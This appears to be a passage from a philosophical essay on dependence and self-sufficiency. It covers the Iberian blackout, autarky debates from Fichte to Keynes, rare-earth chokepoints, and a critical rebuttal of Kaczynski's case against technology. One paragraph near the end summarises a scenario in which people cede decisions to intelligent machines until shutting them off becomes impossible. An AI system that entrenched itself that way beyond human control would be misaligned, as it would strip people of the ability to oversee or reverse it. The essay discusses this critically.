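The sum still leaves out the danger that one failure can cause another. If the wells in a valley dry up, everyone who used them turns to the mains at once, and the pressure drops for the people who already relied on the mains.

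### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, it was the most severe blackout on the European system in over twenty years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to avoid damage. But many also help hold the voltage down while they are running, by absorbing reactive power. When one disconnects, the voltage rises for the rest, and more disconnect. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts dropped out in Granada. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts dropped out in Badajoz, and a second after that 928 megawatts in five provinces. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. The grid's automatic defences cut off customers, which helps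 when there is too little electricity but could not stop a collapse that began with too much voltage.

The panel found several contributing causes. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, and the Spanish limit was close to the level at which generators disconnect. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to changes in voltage, and some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Operators manually switched the equipment that lowers voltage, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of its capacity was connected. They had also calmed an earlier disturbance on the lines, and doing so raised the voltage slightly.

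Spain had many generators, in different places and with different owners, but their number was a poor guide to how secure the supply was, because they shared the same lines and each failure made the next more likely. Households that generated their own electricity could lose power too. One manufacturer reported that small units such as household solar panels had shut down as the voltage rose. Most rooftop systems also switch off when the grid does, unless the owner has installed a battery and the equipment to run the house separately. A family that produced as much electricity as it used over the year could therefore have had none on a sunny afternoon, when a neighbour with no panels could still cook on a camping stove.

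Spain's links to other countries' grids helped to bring the power back, because Spain restarted its grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco. Being able to disconnect in an emergency is also useful, since the rest of Europe was undisturbed once the lines to France had disconnected. Countries can have that ability without keeping their grids permanently apart. The recommendations that ENTSO-E (2026) summarises include better monitoring and closer coordination between the companies that run the system, but do not include separating national grids.

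### Three arguments for national self-sufficiency

Aristotle admired a territory that produces every crop but accepted that a city must import what it lacks. Some modern writers have wanted countries to be more self-sufficient than that, mainly for reasons other than resilience.

In *The Closed Commercial State* (1800), the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte proposed a strict plan for national self-sufficiency. He thought everyone has a right to live by working, so the state must make sure that each person can sell what he makes and buy what he needs. To do this, it would fix prices and the number of people in each trade. Foreign trade would upset these arrangements, because no government can control what foreigners buy or charge. Fichte therefore wanted the state to forbid its citizens to trade abroad and to replace their gold and silver with a national money that would be worthless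 elsewhere. Governments could still barter goods that depend on climate, such as northern grain for southern wine.

In this scheme self-sufficiency is a means to secure work for all. Fichte also expected it to produce a strong national character and to bring peace, because he blamed many wars on rivalry over trade. But he thought peace would come only after the state had reached its "natural borders", within which it could supply itself. He expected the state to occupy any land it lacked and then give up conquest for good, though its neighbours would have had reason to doubt that it would stop.

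Mohandas Gandhi, who led the campaign for India's independence from Britain, called his aim *swaraj*, or self-rule. India bought much of its cloth from English mills, and Gandhi asked Indians to spin cotton by hand and wear *khadi*, the cloth woven from it. *Gandhiji on Khadi* describes the spinning wheel as a symbol of India's poverty that Gandhi turned into one of self-reliance and non-violence. From about 1934 he urged villagers to make khadi for their own use first, not just for sale. A family that wears its own khadi still has clothes if townspeople stop buying it.

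Gandhi did not want independence for the country alone. In his pamphlet *Constructive Programme*, which the Satyagraha Foundation has republished, he says that complete independence means "the independence of every unit, be it the humblest of the nation". He adds that it is never exclusive and is "wholly compatible with interdependence within or without". In an article of 1942 he imagined a village that met its own vital wants, such as food and cotton, and relied on its neighbours for much else. And in 1929 he had written that interdependence ought to be as much an ideal for human beings as self-sufficiency, partly because people who need nobody find it hard to get over their egotism. (This is close to MacIntyre's complaint about the great-souled man.)

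Of these three writers, Gandhi comes nearest to valuing self-sufficiency for its own sake, but he treated home-made cloth as a means of giving farmers work in idle months, boycotting British goods, and linking the educated with the poor. He seems to have valued self-rule for itself, along with the discipline of doing necessary work with one's own hands, and he found the monotony of that work exhilarating. That makes spinning a form of self-reliance, though someone who finds it merely dull could still accept the political argument for it.

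The British economist John Maynard Keynes grew up thinking of free trade as almost part of the moral law. His *National Self-Sufficiency*, published in The Yale Review in July 1933, explains why he changed his mind. He had given the text as a lecture in Dublin while, according to Conversable Economist's *Keynes, Free Trade and the Nationalist Impulse* (2025), the Irish Free State and Britain were fighting a trade war.

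Keynes gives peace and freedom to experiment as his two main reasons for greater national self-sufficiency. He thought that the struggle for foreign markets and the need to protect investments abroad were more likely to make nations enemies than friends, contrary to what free traders had promised. He particularly disliked distant ownership, in which "I am irresponsible towards what I own". Freedom to experiment mattered because he believed that Britain needed very low interest rates to become as prosperous as it could be. If money could move freely to wherever it earned most, he expected rates to settle at about the same level everywhere, so Britain could not lower its own. He says that ideas, knowledge, hospitality and travel should be international, but "let goods be homespun whenever it is reasonably and conveniently possible".

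Keynes valued national self-sufficiency as a way to create conditions in which countries can pursue other ideals safely, not as "an ideal in itself". His case therefore fails wherever a country can get peace and room to experiment with less sacrifice. Part of it is already dated, because governments can restrict flows of money and still trade in goods, as many did in the decades after the Second World War. His argument about interest rates therefore never required countries to produce their goods at home.

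Keynes ends by warning of three dangers: silliness, haste and intolerance. He thought the Irish Free State was much too small for a high degree of self-sufficiency except at great cost, and that a rapid change would destroy so much wealth that people would turn against it. He called intolerance the worst of the three and pointed to Stalin's Russia, where nobody was left to tell the government it was making a mistake.

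### What autarky has cost

Keynes guessed that greater self-sufficiency would cost something but might be "a luxury which we can afford". Economists have had few chances to check this, because countries rarely do without foreign trade altogether (autarky).

Japan had almost no foreign trade for over two hundred years, until Western powers forced it to open its ports in 1859. Within seven years it had nearly free trade. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, asked how much richer Japan would have had to be in its last closed years, 1851 to 1853, to afford what it could have consumed with trade.

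If Japan sells silk that was worth 100 coins at the old Japanese prices, and uses the proceeds to buy foreign cloth that would have cost 150 coins at those prices, trade has made Japan better off by at most 50 coins. The gain may be smaller because the people who made the extra silk no longer make what they made before. Bernhofen and Brown did this calculation with Japan's imports and exports from 1868 to 1875, adjusted for the economy's growth since the early 1850s. The gain came to no more than 8 or 9 per cent of national income.

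An earlier estimate had put the gain as high as 65 per cent. Bernhofen and Brown say that work looked at the wages of city workers, not the whole economy, and covered years when Japan was importing Western machinery. Their own figure leaves out what Japan learned from abroad, which they think probably mattered much more. It is also an average, and they cite research suggesting that the real wages of urban day labourers fell by half, so some people had good reason to prefer the closed country.

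The United States tried something similar by choice. Britain and France were at war, and both were seizing American ships. In December 1807, at President Thomas Jefferson's request, Congress forbade American ships to sail to foreign ports, hoping to protect them and put pressure on Britain. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million to $9 million in a year. Cotton, flour, tobacco and rice piled up at home and their prices fell by about 27 per cent, while the prices of imported goods rose by about a third.

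Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, valued US trade in 1807 at the prices that held during the embargo. At those prices, the goods Americans had imported were worth $47 million more than the exports and shipping services that had paid for them. He subtracted about $14 million, mainly to account for customs duties the government still collected and for people switching to other products. That left a loss of $33 million, or about 5 per cent of national income. The loss could be as low as 4 per cent or as high as nearly 6, depending on how easily people switched.

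Jefferson's embargo didn't change Britain's policy. Merchants began to break the law, and some New Englanders talked of leaving the Union. The House of Representatives had supported the embargo by 82 votes to 45, but in February 1809 it voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. Keynes would have called the embargo a perfect example of haste, and a country that took thirty years to become self-sufficient would presumably lose less.

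Neither case shows what a country would lose today by bringing production home, because factories now buy parts from all over the world. *Understanding trade dependency and the impacts of disruptions*, published in 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a model of the world economy to compare two regimes. In one, countries trade much as they do now. In the other, every country raises tariffs, subsidises its own producers and restricts purchases from abroad. The second regime could cut world trade by more than 18 per cent and world income by more than 5 per cent. Individual countries would lose between 1.1 and 12.2 per cent of their income.

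The OECD then simulated the same kinds of disruption in both versions of the world economy, to see whether countries that made more at home would at least be steadier. On the whole they weren't, and national income became less stable in more than half of the economies. Factories that buy at home are safer from a strike in a foreign port but more exposed to a flood or a strike in their own country, and they have fewer alternative suppliers. The OECD's other modelling suggests that most of the disruption a sector suffers starts elsewhere in its own country's economy.

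These results considerably weaken the claim that national self-sufficiency is worth its cost as insurance. Someone who thinks it good in itself could accept them, but would have to hold that it is worth 5 per cent of everyone's income every year, a loss the poor would feel most. The results are less reassuring about particular goods, because the model puts raw materials into broad groups, which the OECD warns may make it look too easy to replace one with another. A carmaker that can't get a few grams of the right metal can't use a cheaper one just because the model counts both as "minerals".

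### Chokepoints

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described how trade makes a country richer, which can make it stronger, and also gives it influence over any partner that would find the trade hard to replace. In the 1930s Germany bought crops from south-eastern Europe on generous terms. By 1938 it accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. If the trade had stopped, Bulgarian farmers would have lost their main customer, but most Germans would have been little affected.

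Hirschman looked at trade between pairs of countries. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) that this misses the power that comes from controlling the centre of a network. Most international bank payments, for example, rely on messages sent through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. Governments with authority over such a hub can use it to watch others or, in what Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, to shut them out. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under pressure from the United States and the European Union. Iran did very little trade with the United States, so by Hirschman's measure the Americans should have had almost no power over it. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court work in much the same way, since the court's European suppliers also need American banks.

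Factories can be chokepoints too. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China does most of the mining and over nine-tenths of the refining, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In *Global value chain dependencies under the magnifying glass*, Schwellnus, Haramboure and colleagues (2023) call China the most critical chokepoint across a broad range of industries, as both a buyer and a seller.

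In April 2025 China began requiring exporters of seven rare earths to get a licence for each sale. In October it announced much wider controls, which covered more metals as well as foreign products that contained Chinese metals. It suspended the October measures for a year after a summit between Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, without giving further details (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The April licence requirement is still in force.

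China has treated other metals in the same way. In late November it suspended until 27 January its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept the ban on sales to the American military. A trade researcher quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times calls this "continued goodwill and flexibility" (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

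An American magnet factory that gets all the metal it needs this winter still depends on the Chinese government's goodwill, as a person under Pettit's kind master depends on his. It gets permission for only two months at a time, and its owners know that a quarrel over something else could end the supply. The Chinese government could fairly reply that the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China on similar terms. If so, the two countries resemble the evenly matched gunslingers, and each has had a reason to negotiate. This complicates Keynes's view that close economic ties endanger peace, because the ties gave both governments a weapon but also something to lose by using it.

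If a carmaker buys magnets from ten firms in ten countries but all ten use metal refined in China, a single decision in Beijing can stop them all. By the same arithmetic as with the two water suppliers, an eleventh magnet firm would add almost no protection, but one refinery elsewhere could add a lot, even if it were outside the carmaker's own country. After rare-earth shipments from China to Japan stalled during a dispute in 2010, Japan lent money to Lynas, an Australian mining company that built a refinery in Malaysia. Japan still depended on imports but had another source. A stockpile also helps, as the tank did for the household, because it gives a country time to find a new supplier.

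Such precautions cost far less than closing a country's borders, but somebody has to pay for them even in years when nothing goes wrong. A refinery outside China may be more expensive to run, and a carmaker that buys from it would then lose customers to rivals with cheaper suppliers. Governments therefore have a reason to subsidise a second source or to require companies to keep one. This applies only to goods that are both important and hard to replace, which are a small part of what a country imports.

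### Technological sovereignty

European governments increasingly discuss this problem under the name "technological sovereignty". Defenders of the idea mostly deny that they want countries to make everything at home. In 2020, Jakob Edler and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research defined it as a state's ability to provide the technologies it considers critical, or to obtain them from elsewhere without one-sided dependence. Christoph March and Ina Schieferdecker's "Technological Sovereignty as Ability, Not Autarky" (2023) makes the same point in its title. A country that buys all its chips abroad could be sovereign in this sense if several sellers in different countries were willing to supply it.

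Sceptics worry less about the definition than about how governments will use it. Almost any industry can claim to be critical when subsidies are available, and an expensive national product that no other country buys may be less secure than an imported one, because fewer people find its faults. Small countries also face the difficulty that Keynes saw in Ireland. Estonia can't make its own chips, so its sovereignty has to come through the European Union, which replaces dependence on American companies with dependence on decisions by larger members. That may be a good exchange, because Estonia has a vote in the Union and none in Washington.

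Defenders have a better argument for keeping some work at home even when foreign suppliers are plentiful. A country that doesn't make a product may end up with nobody who understands it, and its government won't be able to tell good versions from bad ones or know when to change suppliers. The same worry arises about doctors who can't find polyps without a program. This argument justifies training engineers and keeping a few laboratories and factories busy, but it doesn't require the country to produce everything it uses.

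The word "sovereignty" also makes it easy to confuse a country's freedom with its citizens' freedom. Thomas Hobbes pointed out in *Leviathan* (1651) that the city of Lucca had *Libertas* written on its towers, but the word referred to the city's liberty, and nobody could infer from it that a man in Lucca had more liberty than a man in Constantinople. Fichte's closed state would be freer than any other from foreign pressure, yet its citizens would need permission to enter a trade, and only scholars and a few artists could travel abroad. A 2019 Russian law lets the authorities cut the country's internet off from the rest of the world and control its traffic centrally. The law may protect Russia against a foreign attack, but it also helps the government decide what Russians can read.

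In *Hind Swaraj* (1909), a dialogue about independence, Gandhi accuses an impatient nationalist of wanting "English rule without the Englishman". For Gandhi, self-rule meant more than replacing foreign masters with local ones, so he insisted on independence for the humblest unit. But the passage quoted in *Gandhiji on Villages* describes society as an "oceanic circle" with the individual at the centre, "always ready to perish for the village". Villagers unwilling to die for the village, or to spin yarn, might want some protection from it.

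The two kinds of freedom are still connected. The historian Quentin Skinner argued in *Liberty Before Liberalism* (1998) that the Roman writers and their English followers thought people could be free only in a free state. Pettit's account of domination helps to explain why. Citizens can control the power that rules them only if their government can act on their decisions. Suppose that voters elect a government to tax foreign software companies, and it drops the plan because one of those companies runs the country's hospitals and tax office. The voters still have all their rights, but their votes have counted for less. So a country's independence from other people's will matters to its citizens, though it isn't enough to make them free.

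If this is right, the value of a country's independence depends on what it does for the people who live there. "National Self-Determination" (1990), by Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz, similarly defends a group's right to govern itself mainly on the grounds that self-government contributes to its members' well-being. Some people feel that it is good in itself for a nation to run its own affairs, and would rather live under a bad government of their own than a good foreign one. We can respect that preference, as we respect a person's wish to make her own mistakes, but the people who suffer from a government's mistakes are often not the ones who chose it.

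A government that moves its records from an American cloud provider to a domestic one removes a foreign government's power to cut off access to them, which is a gain. But the move doesn't necessarily make its citizens freer. If the domestic provider must hand over any customer's files whenever a minister asks, a journalist who keeps notes there may have been safer with the American one.

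## The argument for rejecting modern technology

Each worry about dependence has so far had a remedy that leaves the system running, such as a law against cutting off water, a second refinery or a hand pump kept for emergencies. Some writers think such remedies are hopeless and that people should give up modern technology altogether. Their case has five steps:

1. Governing one's own life, or meeting one's needs by one's own effort, is a great good.
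2. Complex technological systems necessarily reduce it.
3. Nobody can reform these systems piece by piece so that they stop reducing it.
4. This loss outweighs everything the systems provide.
5. People should therefore reject them.

Several of the writers who argued most carefully that technology reduces freedom and resists reform never concluded that we should do without it.

### Systems that reshape their users

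The French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote about "technique". *Technique and Control*, a study of his work, explains that the word covers machines, organisations and the habit of looking for the most efficient way to do everything. A school timetable is therefore technique as much as a tractor is. Ellul thought technique grows by its own momentum, because every success creates problems that require more technique to solve. Cars, for example, cause traffic jams and pollution, which then require traffic engineers and exhaust filters.

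Ellul also thought that people adapt to machines at least as often as machines adapt to people. They learn from advertising to want what the factories make, and films and sport compensate them for dull work. He suspected that many workers who say they are satisfied have gone numb.

*The Future Does Not Compute* (Talbott, 1995) lists three reasons Ellul gave for thinking we can't master technology. People defer to whatever the network of machines seems to require. Technology advances in too many directions at once for anyone to judge where it is going. And it changes so fast that any attempt at control comes too late.

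The American political theorist Langdon Winner had a related worry, that people adjust their goals to suit the means they happen to have. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) calls this "reverse adaptation". Suppose a hospital buys an expensive scanner, sends more patients to be scanned to recover the cost, and ends up judging its doctors by the number of scans they order, though nobody decided that scanning was the hospital's purpose. Unlike a power cut, this threatens autonomy by helping to shape the doctors' goals, even though they still make choices. Winner suggested that people might disconnect some systems for a while to learn how much they depend on them, a much milder step than giving them up.

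John Zerzan, an American anarchist, wants to give up modern technology and much else. According to *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming, 2024), green anarchists like Zerzan treat technology as only one part of "civilisation", along with racism, sexism and colonialism. A master's thesis by Lagarde (2022) discusses Zerzan's view that the trouble began with symbolic culture, which includes language, art and number. He admires hunter-gatherers, who he thinks lived as equals and had plenty of leisure.

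### The power process

Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who left a post at Berkeley and went to live alone in a cabin in Montana, accepted all five steps. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 others. The Washington Post (1995) printed his manifesto after he threatened to kill again if nobody published it. He died in prison in 2023. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen 2019) defends discussing his ideas because they are already widely known and it would be worse if nobody examined them carefully.

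Kaczynski's manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, centers on a need he calls the "power process". It has four parts: a goal, effort, reaching the goal, and autonomy. Kaczynski says that a man who could have anything by wishing for it would enjoy himself at first, then become bored and depressed because he would never have to try. Autonomy means working on one's own initiative and under one's own direction. Six friends who plan something together and carry it out have autonomy, but workers under rigid orders do not.

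Kaczynski argues that modern life leaves little room for this process. Getting food and shelter takes hardly any effort beyond obeying an employer. Other goals, such as being safe from a nuclear accident, are beyond any individual's control. People therefore invent goals to strive for, which he calls "surrogate activities". His examples include golf, stamp collecting and most scientific research.

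Kaczynski mostly treats autonomy as a psychological need. He blames its absence for boredom, depression and low self-esteem, though he admits that some people seem to need very little of it. Fleming traces the power process to the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman, and concludes that Kaczynski opposed technology mainly for evolutionary and psychological reasons. Anyone who argues this way has to show that people suffer without the power process.

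But Kaczynski also says that he would oppose industrial society even if most people were satisfied with it, because it is "demeaning" to meet this need through surrogate activities. This is a claim about dignity, so no discovery about happiness could refute it. He moves between the two claims when it suits him. If people are content, he can say that their contentment is degrading, and if we ask why a contented person should mind, he can point to people who are depressed.

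His test for a surrogate activity doesn't support the claim about dignity. A pursuit is a surrogate if a person wouldn't feel seriously deprived of it when he had to spend most of his time meeting his physical needs in ways that used his mind and body in varied and interesting ways. The Japanese emperor Hirohito, who studied marine biology, would not have missed it, so his research was a surrogate. But a hunter who became a marine biologist and loved it might not miss hunting either. The test shows only that one absorbing activity can replace another. By this test, Ruth's work as an architect might also be a surrogate, even though people live in the houses she designs.

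The psychological claim, that industrial life frustrates a basic human need, is more promising, but the evidence for it is weak. Eric Galbraith and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 3,000 people in 19 small-scale communities, most of which had very little money, how satisfied they were with their lives. The average answer was 6.8 out of 10, so people can evidently be content without much of what industry produces. But surveys in rich countries find about the same level of satisfaction, which is hard to explain if the psychological claim is true. Kaczynski and Ellul would both distrust the answers from rich countries. But if people's reports about their own lives can't be trusted, we can't rely on hunter-gatherers' reports either.

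### Does living off the land make people free?

Kaczynski defines freedom as control, alone or in a small group, over the life-and-death matters of one's existence, such as food, shelter and defence. He adds that nobody is free while someone else has power over them, however kindly that person uses it. This resembles Pettit's point about the kind master. But producing one's own food does not secure freedom of this kind, since a serf who grew all his own food was still in his lord's power.

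Kaczynski thinks that technology affects freedom more than laws do. He says that most of the Indian nations of New England were monarchies and that dictators ruled many cities of Renaissance Italy, yet people there seem to have had more personal freedom than modern Americans, partly because their rulers had no organised police, fast communications or files on everybody. The argument has some force, since a king three days' ride away can't supervise people's daily lives, but a husband or a headman can. Moen points out that Kaczynski worries about bureaucracies that oppress people today but not about the tribes that oppressed them before.

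His preference for small groups has a similar weakness. He says that when a decision affects a million people, each of them has on average only a millionth share in making it. That is true, but the subject of the decision also matters. A young woman with one voice in six in a household that decides whom she will marry has less control over her life than a woman who chooses her own husband and has one vote in a million on how to regulate the power grid.

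His best argument is about cars. At first nobody had to buy one, and a walker could ignore them. Cars then let people move farther from their work and shops, until many could not get by without one. Those who still walked had to wait at traffic lights. So a technology that begins as an extra option may not stay optional, and it can remove options people had before. The driver who can park only by using a smartphone is a small example.

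We also have to weigh the options people gain from technology against the ones they lose. Before industry, most people in nearly every country had to farm, so a choice like Rosa's among ten trades was rare. Machines and medicine now let ordinary people read after dark, visit a sister in another city, or decide how many children to have. Ruth can cross town by herself in a powered wheelchair. When the harvest fails, a family that lives on its own crops can think of little except survival, and for that year it lives much like Raz's hounded woman.

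Hunter-gatherers may have done better than farmers. In the 1960s the anthropologist Richard Lee reported that the !Kung of the Kalahari spent less than twenty hours a week getting food. When he later added toolmaking and housework, the total came to about 42 hours, still less than many employed parents work now if we count their housework. But this way of life needs a great deal of land for each person, and probably only a few million people lived on Earth before farming began.

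If striving for necessities were as fulfilling as Kaczynski thinks, people should miss it when it ends. Florencia Devoto, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested something close to this in *Happiness on Tap* (2012), a study of families in Tangier, Morocco, who fetched water from public taps. A randomly chosen group got help with taking out a loan to connect their homes to the mains. Families who connected did not become noticeably richer or healthier, but they were happier, quarrelled less about water and had more time, which they spent resting and seeing friends.

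The study counts against the general claim that large systems *necessarily* reduce autonomy, because mains water gave these families hours to use as they liked and took away a task that few people would choose. It doesn't show that nobody would miss more exciting kinds of subsistence work, such as hunting. The finding is also a weaker objection to Winner's worry than to Kaczynski's, because counting hours and options doesn't show whether a system has changed what people want.

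### Systems that people have reformed

Kaczynski argues that piecemeal reform can't protect freedom. In his view, the parts of the technological system depend on one another, so nobody can keep modern medicine and drop the chemical industry. Each new device looks desirable on its own, but he thinks that together they are harmful. He adds that laws eventually lapse or change, while people never give up a useful invention except for a better one. He compares reformers to a man whose stronger neighbour keeps demanding his land and settling for half of each demand, until the man has nothing left.

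Moen explains that Kaczynski added an argument from competition in a later book. He argued that groups that limit their use of a technology will lose out to groups that don't, and so disappear. Moen agrees that this is a real problem, and that nobody can control technology very well without being able to predict its effects.

Reform is difficult, but it has sometimes worked, which counts against Kaczynski's view that it is impossible. In the manifesto he says that no one knows what will happen as a result of ozone depletion. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that caused it. They have since eliminated about 99 per cent of them, without people having to give up refrigerators, which used to rely on them. In 2022 a United Nations scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. Competition did not defeat the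 agreement, because its members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside.

Kaczynski grants that society may solve its environmental problems, because the system needs a habitable planet, but he says it has no similar need to preserve freedom. So a better test is whether any reform has given people more control over their lives.

People have sometimes won back freedom within modern technological societies, including from cars. In 1977 the Dutch city of Groningen divided its centre into four parts and stopped motorists from driving directly between them, though cyclists and pedestrians still could. Other Dutch towns also took space back from cars. More than 3,000 people died on the roads of the Netherlands in 1971, and about 700 a year do now. A full-time worker in Western Europe typically worked around 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and works well under 2,000 now,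 partly because unions forced employers and governments to shorten the day. Disabled people left institutions, and the law stopped English water companies from disconnecting homes.

One of Kaczynski's "principles" of history seems to rule out such examples in advance. He says that a small change to a long-term trend almost always fades, and that if it lasts, this is only because the trend was already going that way. No reform could then count against him, because he can say that the trend defeated any reform that failed and favoured any that succeeded. He admits that the principle is almost a tautology, but he relies on it to prove that reformers can't win.

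Ellul's idea that technique grows by itself needs a similar correction. *Technique and Control* points out that he understates the role of governments and businesses. It gives the example of early printing shops, which printed for the church, the state, scholars and rebels, and kept looking for new customers because they had debts to pay. The American military paid for the first computer networks for its own purposes. If people with purposes drive technology, other people can oppose them. Ellul's own definition allows for this. The Society Pages notes that he counted human beings as part of technique, which would collapse without their assent.

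Gradual dependence on machines that make decisions is the hardest case for a reformer. In 1995 Kaczynski imagined that people would let intelligent machines make more and more decisions because the machines got better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complicated for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide", though nobody would have seized power or chosen to give it up. This danger is more serious than the loss of a single skill, and it is a good reason to act early, while people can still do without the machines. Moen notes that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, who both defend technology, share some of Kaczynski's fears, but they recommend research on the risks, stronger institutions and more cooperation between countries.

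If competition makes reform difficult, it makes rejecting technology even harder. A country that gave up industry would be defenseless against any country that kept it, so nearly all countries would have to give it up together. Governments that could agree on that could surely agree on something less drastic. Kaczynski also holds that nobody can predict the results of a large social change or design a new society on paper. Yet he is confident that local communities would tend to have more autonomy after the end of industry, which would be the largest social change in history.

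### What industry provides

According to Moen, every country before the industrial revolution had a standard of living comparable to that of sub-Saharan Africa today, and average global life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. He attributes much of the improvement to fertilisers, farm machinery, chlorinated water, sewers, antibiotics and vaccines.

Most of the rise in life expectancy came from fewer children dying. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013) collected records from hunter-gatherer peoples and past societies, and found that on average about 27 per cent of babies died in their first year and about 46 per cent of children died before they grew up. Today about 4 per cent of children worldwide die before the age of 15.

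Food depends on industry in a similar way. Plants need nitrogen, and since the early twentieth century factories have made nitrogen fertiliser from the air with the Haber-Bosch process, which uses a great deal of energy. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this fertiliser fed 48 per cent of the world's people, a share equal to about four billion people today. Not all of them would starve without it, because people could eat less meat, waste less food and use more manure. But the end of industry would also stop tractors, pumps, lorries and refrigerators.

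Kaczynski begins his manifesto by granting that industry has greatly lengthened life in rich countries. He also says that if the system broke down suddenly, many people would die, because the world can no longer feed itself without advanced technology. He says of these losses that "you can't eat your cake and have it too", but he never properly weighs them against what he hopes to gain.

Moen thinks Kaczynski can be so brief because he judges natural and technological misfortunes by different standards. Kaczynski writes that "primitive man" could accept the risk of disease stoically, since disease is nobody's fault, whereas other people impose modern dangers on us. Moen asks why we shouldn't be stoical about modern dangers too. Kaczynski is comparing how good people's lives are, and a child who dies of measles loses as much as one who dies of pollution, even if we can blame someone only for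 the pollution.

Kaczynski argues that technology can't be reformed because its good and bad parts can't be separated. Anyone who accepts this view has to give up all of the good, including vaccines and clean water, whereas the losses might be bearable if people could abandon only what harms them. Some knowledge could outlast modern technology, since a midwife who knows about germs can save babies with soap and boiled water, but Kaczynski also wanted his followers to burn technical books.

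### From "good in itself" to "worth any price"

Even if autonomy is good in itself and technology reduces it, we may still have gained more than we lost. Showing otherwise requires a premise about how much autonomy is worth compared with health, food, company and life. The argument for rejecting technology usually leaves out this premise, although its conclusion depends mainly on it.

Fleming's earlier study, quoted in UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021), sums up Kaczynski's manifesto in five claims: the technological system is beyond human control, people are badly suited to living in it, it will end in catastrophe, only revolution can prevent this, and left-wing activism is a distraction. None of these claims assigns a value to freedom or compares it with anything else. Moen can't tell from Kaczynski's writings whether he thinks the ultimate good is freedom,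 struggle, naturalness or fulfilment. On Moen's reading, Kaczynski regards industrial life as so bad that people have nothing to lose by fighting it, like prisoners escaping from a concentration camp.

Some philosophers give freedom priority over other goods, as John Rawls did in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) when he held that a just society doesn't trade basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, for greater wealth. But he meant this for societies that already have the material conditions for using those liberties, and he was talking about rights, not about growing one's own food. An argument from autonomy for abandoning industry would have to rank autonomy above even the lives of the people who are supposed to enjoy it. It would be strange to value self-government that highly and accept the deaths of billions of people who could have governed themselves.

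Kaczynski writes that "to many of us" freedom and dignity matter more than a long life. That may be true, and a person is entitled to act on that preference with her own life, as a patient who refuses chemotherapy does, but not with her neighbour's. The end of industry would first kill babies, the old and the sick, along with poor people in cities and in countries that import their food. Ruth would lose her wheelchair, and quite possibly her life. Hardly any of these people have agreed to this sacrifice, and babies can't agree to it.

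The argument is therefore hard to reconcile with its first step. If people should control their own life-and-death matters, a small group of revolutionaries should not decide them for everyone else. Kaczynski would have made the largest such decision anyone has made. In a letter that Fleming quotes, Kaczynski said he would rather see a world with a thousandth as many people, or about eight million.

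Kaczynski could reply that nobody asked us whether we wanted industrial society either. That is a fair complaint about how governments and companies introduce technology, but it is a reason to ask people, and most of them would presumably want to keep the sewers. Someone who wants to live off the land can still try, as Kaczynski did. He says that an opportunity is worthless if society grants it, because people are then still on a leash. Moen answers that, by this standard, nothing industrial society permits could count in its favor. Kaczynski's better complaint is that little wild country remains. According to UnHerd, developers and tourists came to the place where he had settled. That is a good reason to protect wild land and the people who want to live on it.

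Other opponents of technology have rejected Kaczynski's violence and single-mindedness. Zerzan defended him in many ways but wrote that harm to bystanders "is not justifiable". In *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, Fulano objects to making the destruction of technology the overriding goal, because Fulano and his allies have many connected aims. The Lowy Institute reports that a group called Anti-Tech Revolution now wants to dismantle the technological system by legal and non-violent means. If such a group persuaded everyone, it would answer the objection about consent, but not the one about what people would eat. Jacobin's *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger* (2025) predicts that hostility to technology will increase, including at its violent fringe.

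### The argument from collapse

Someone who gives autonomy no special weight might still want to end industrial society to save lives. Kaczynski also makes this argument. He says that the bigger the system grows, the more disastrous its breakdown will be, so if it is going to break down, it had better do so soon.

The case for bringing on a collapse early depends on how likely a later one is. Suppose a collapse today would kill half of the 8.3 billion people alive, or about 4.2 billion. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and a collapse then that also killed half would cause about 5.2 billion deaths. The later collapse would be worse but might never happen, whereas anyone who caused one now would make its deaths certain. If we count only expected deaths, the earlier collapse is better only if the chance of the later one is above 80 per cent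 (8.3 ÷ 10.3). If people came to depend on technology so heavily that the later collapse would kill three-quarters of them, the chance would still have to be more than about 54 per cent.

Even these figures overstate the case for rejecting technology, because they leave out the decades of life that people would enjoy before the later collapse. They also depend on the attempt to end industry succeeding, when it might instead kill a great many people and leave industry in place. Kaczynski himself feared that survivors would soon get the factories running again, in which case a later generation could face the same danger.

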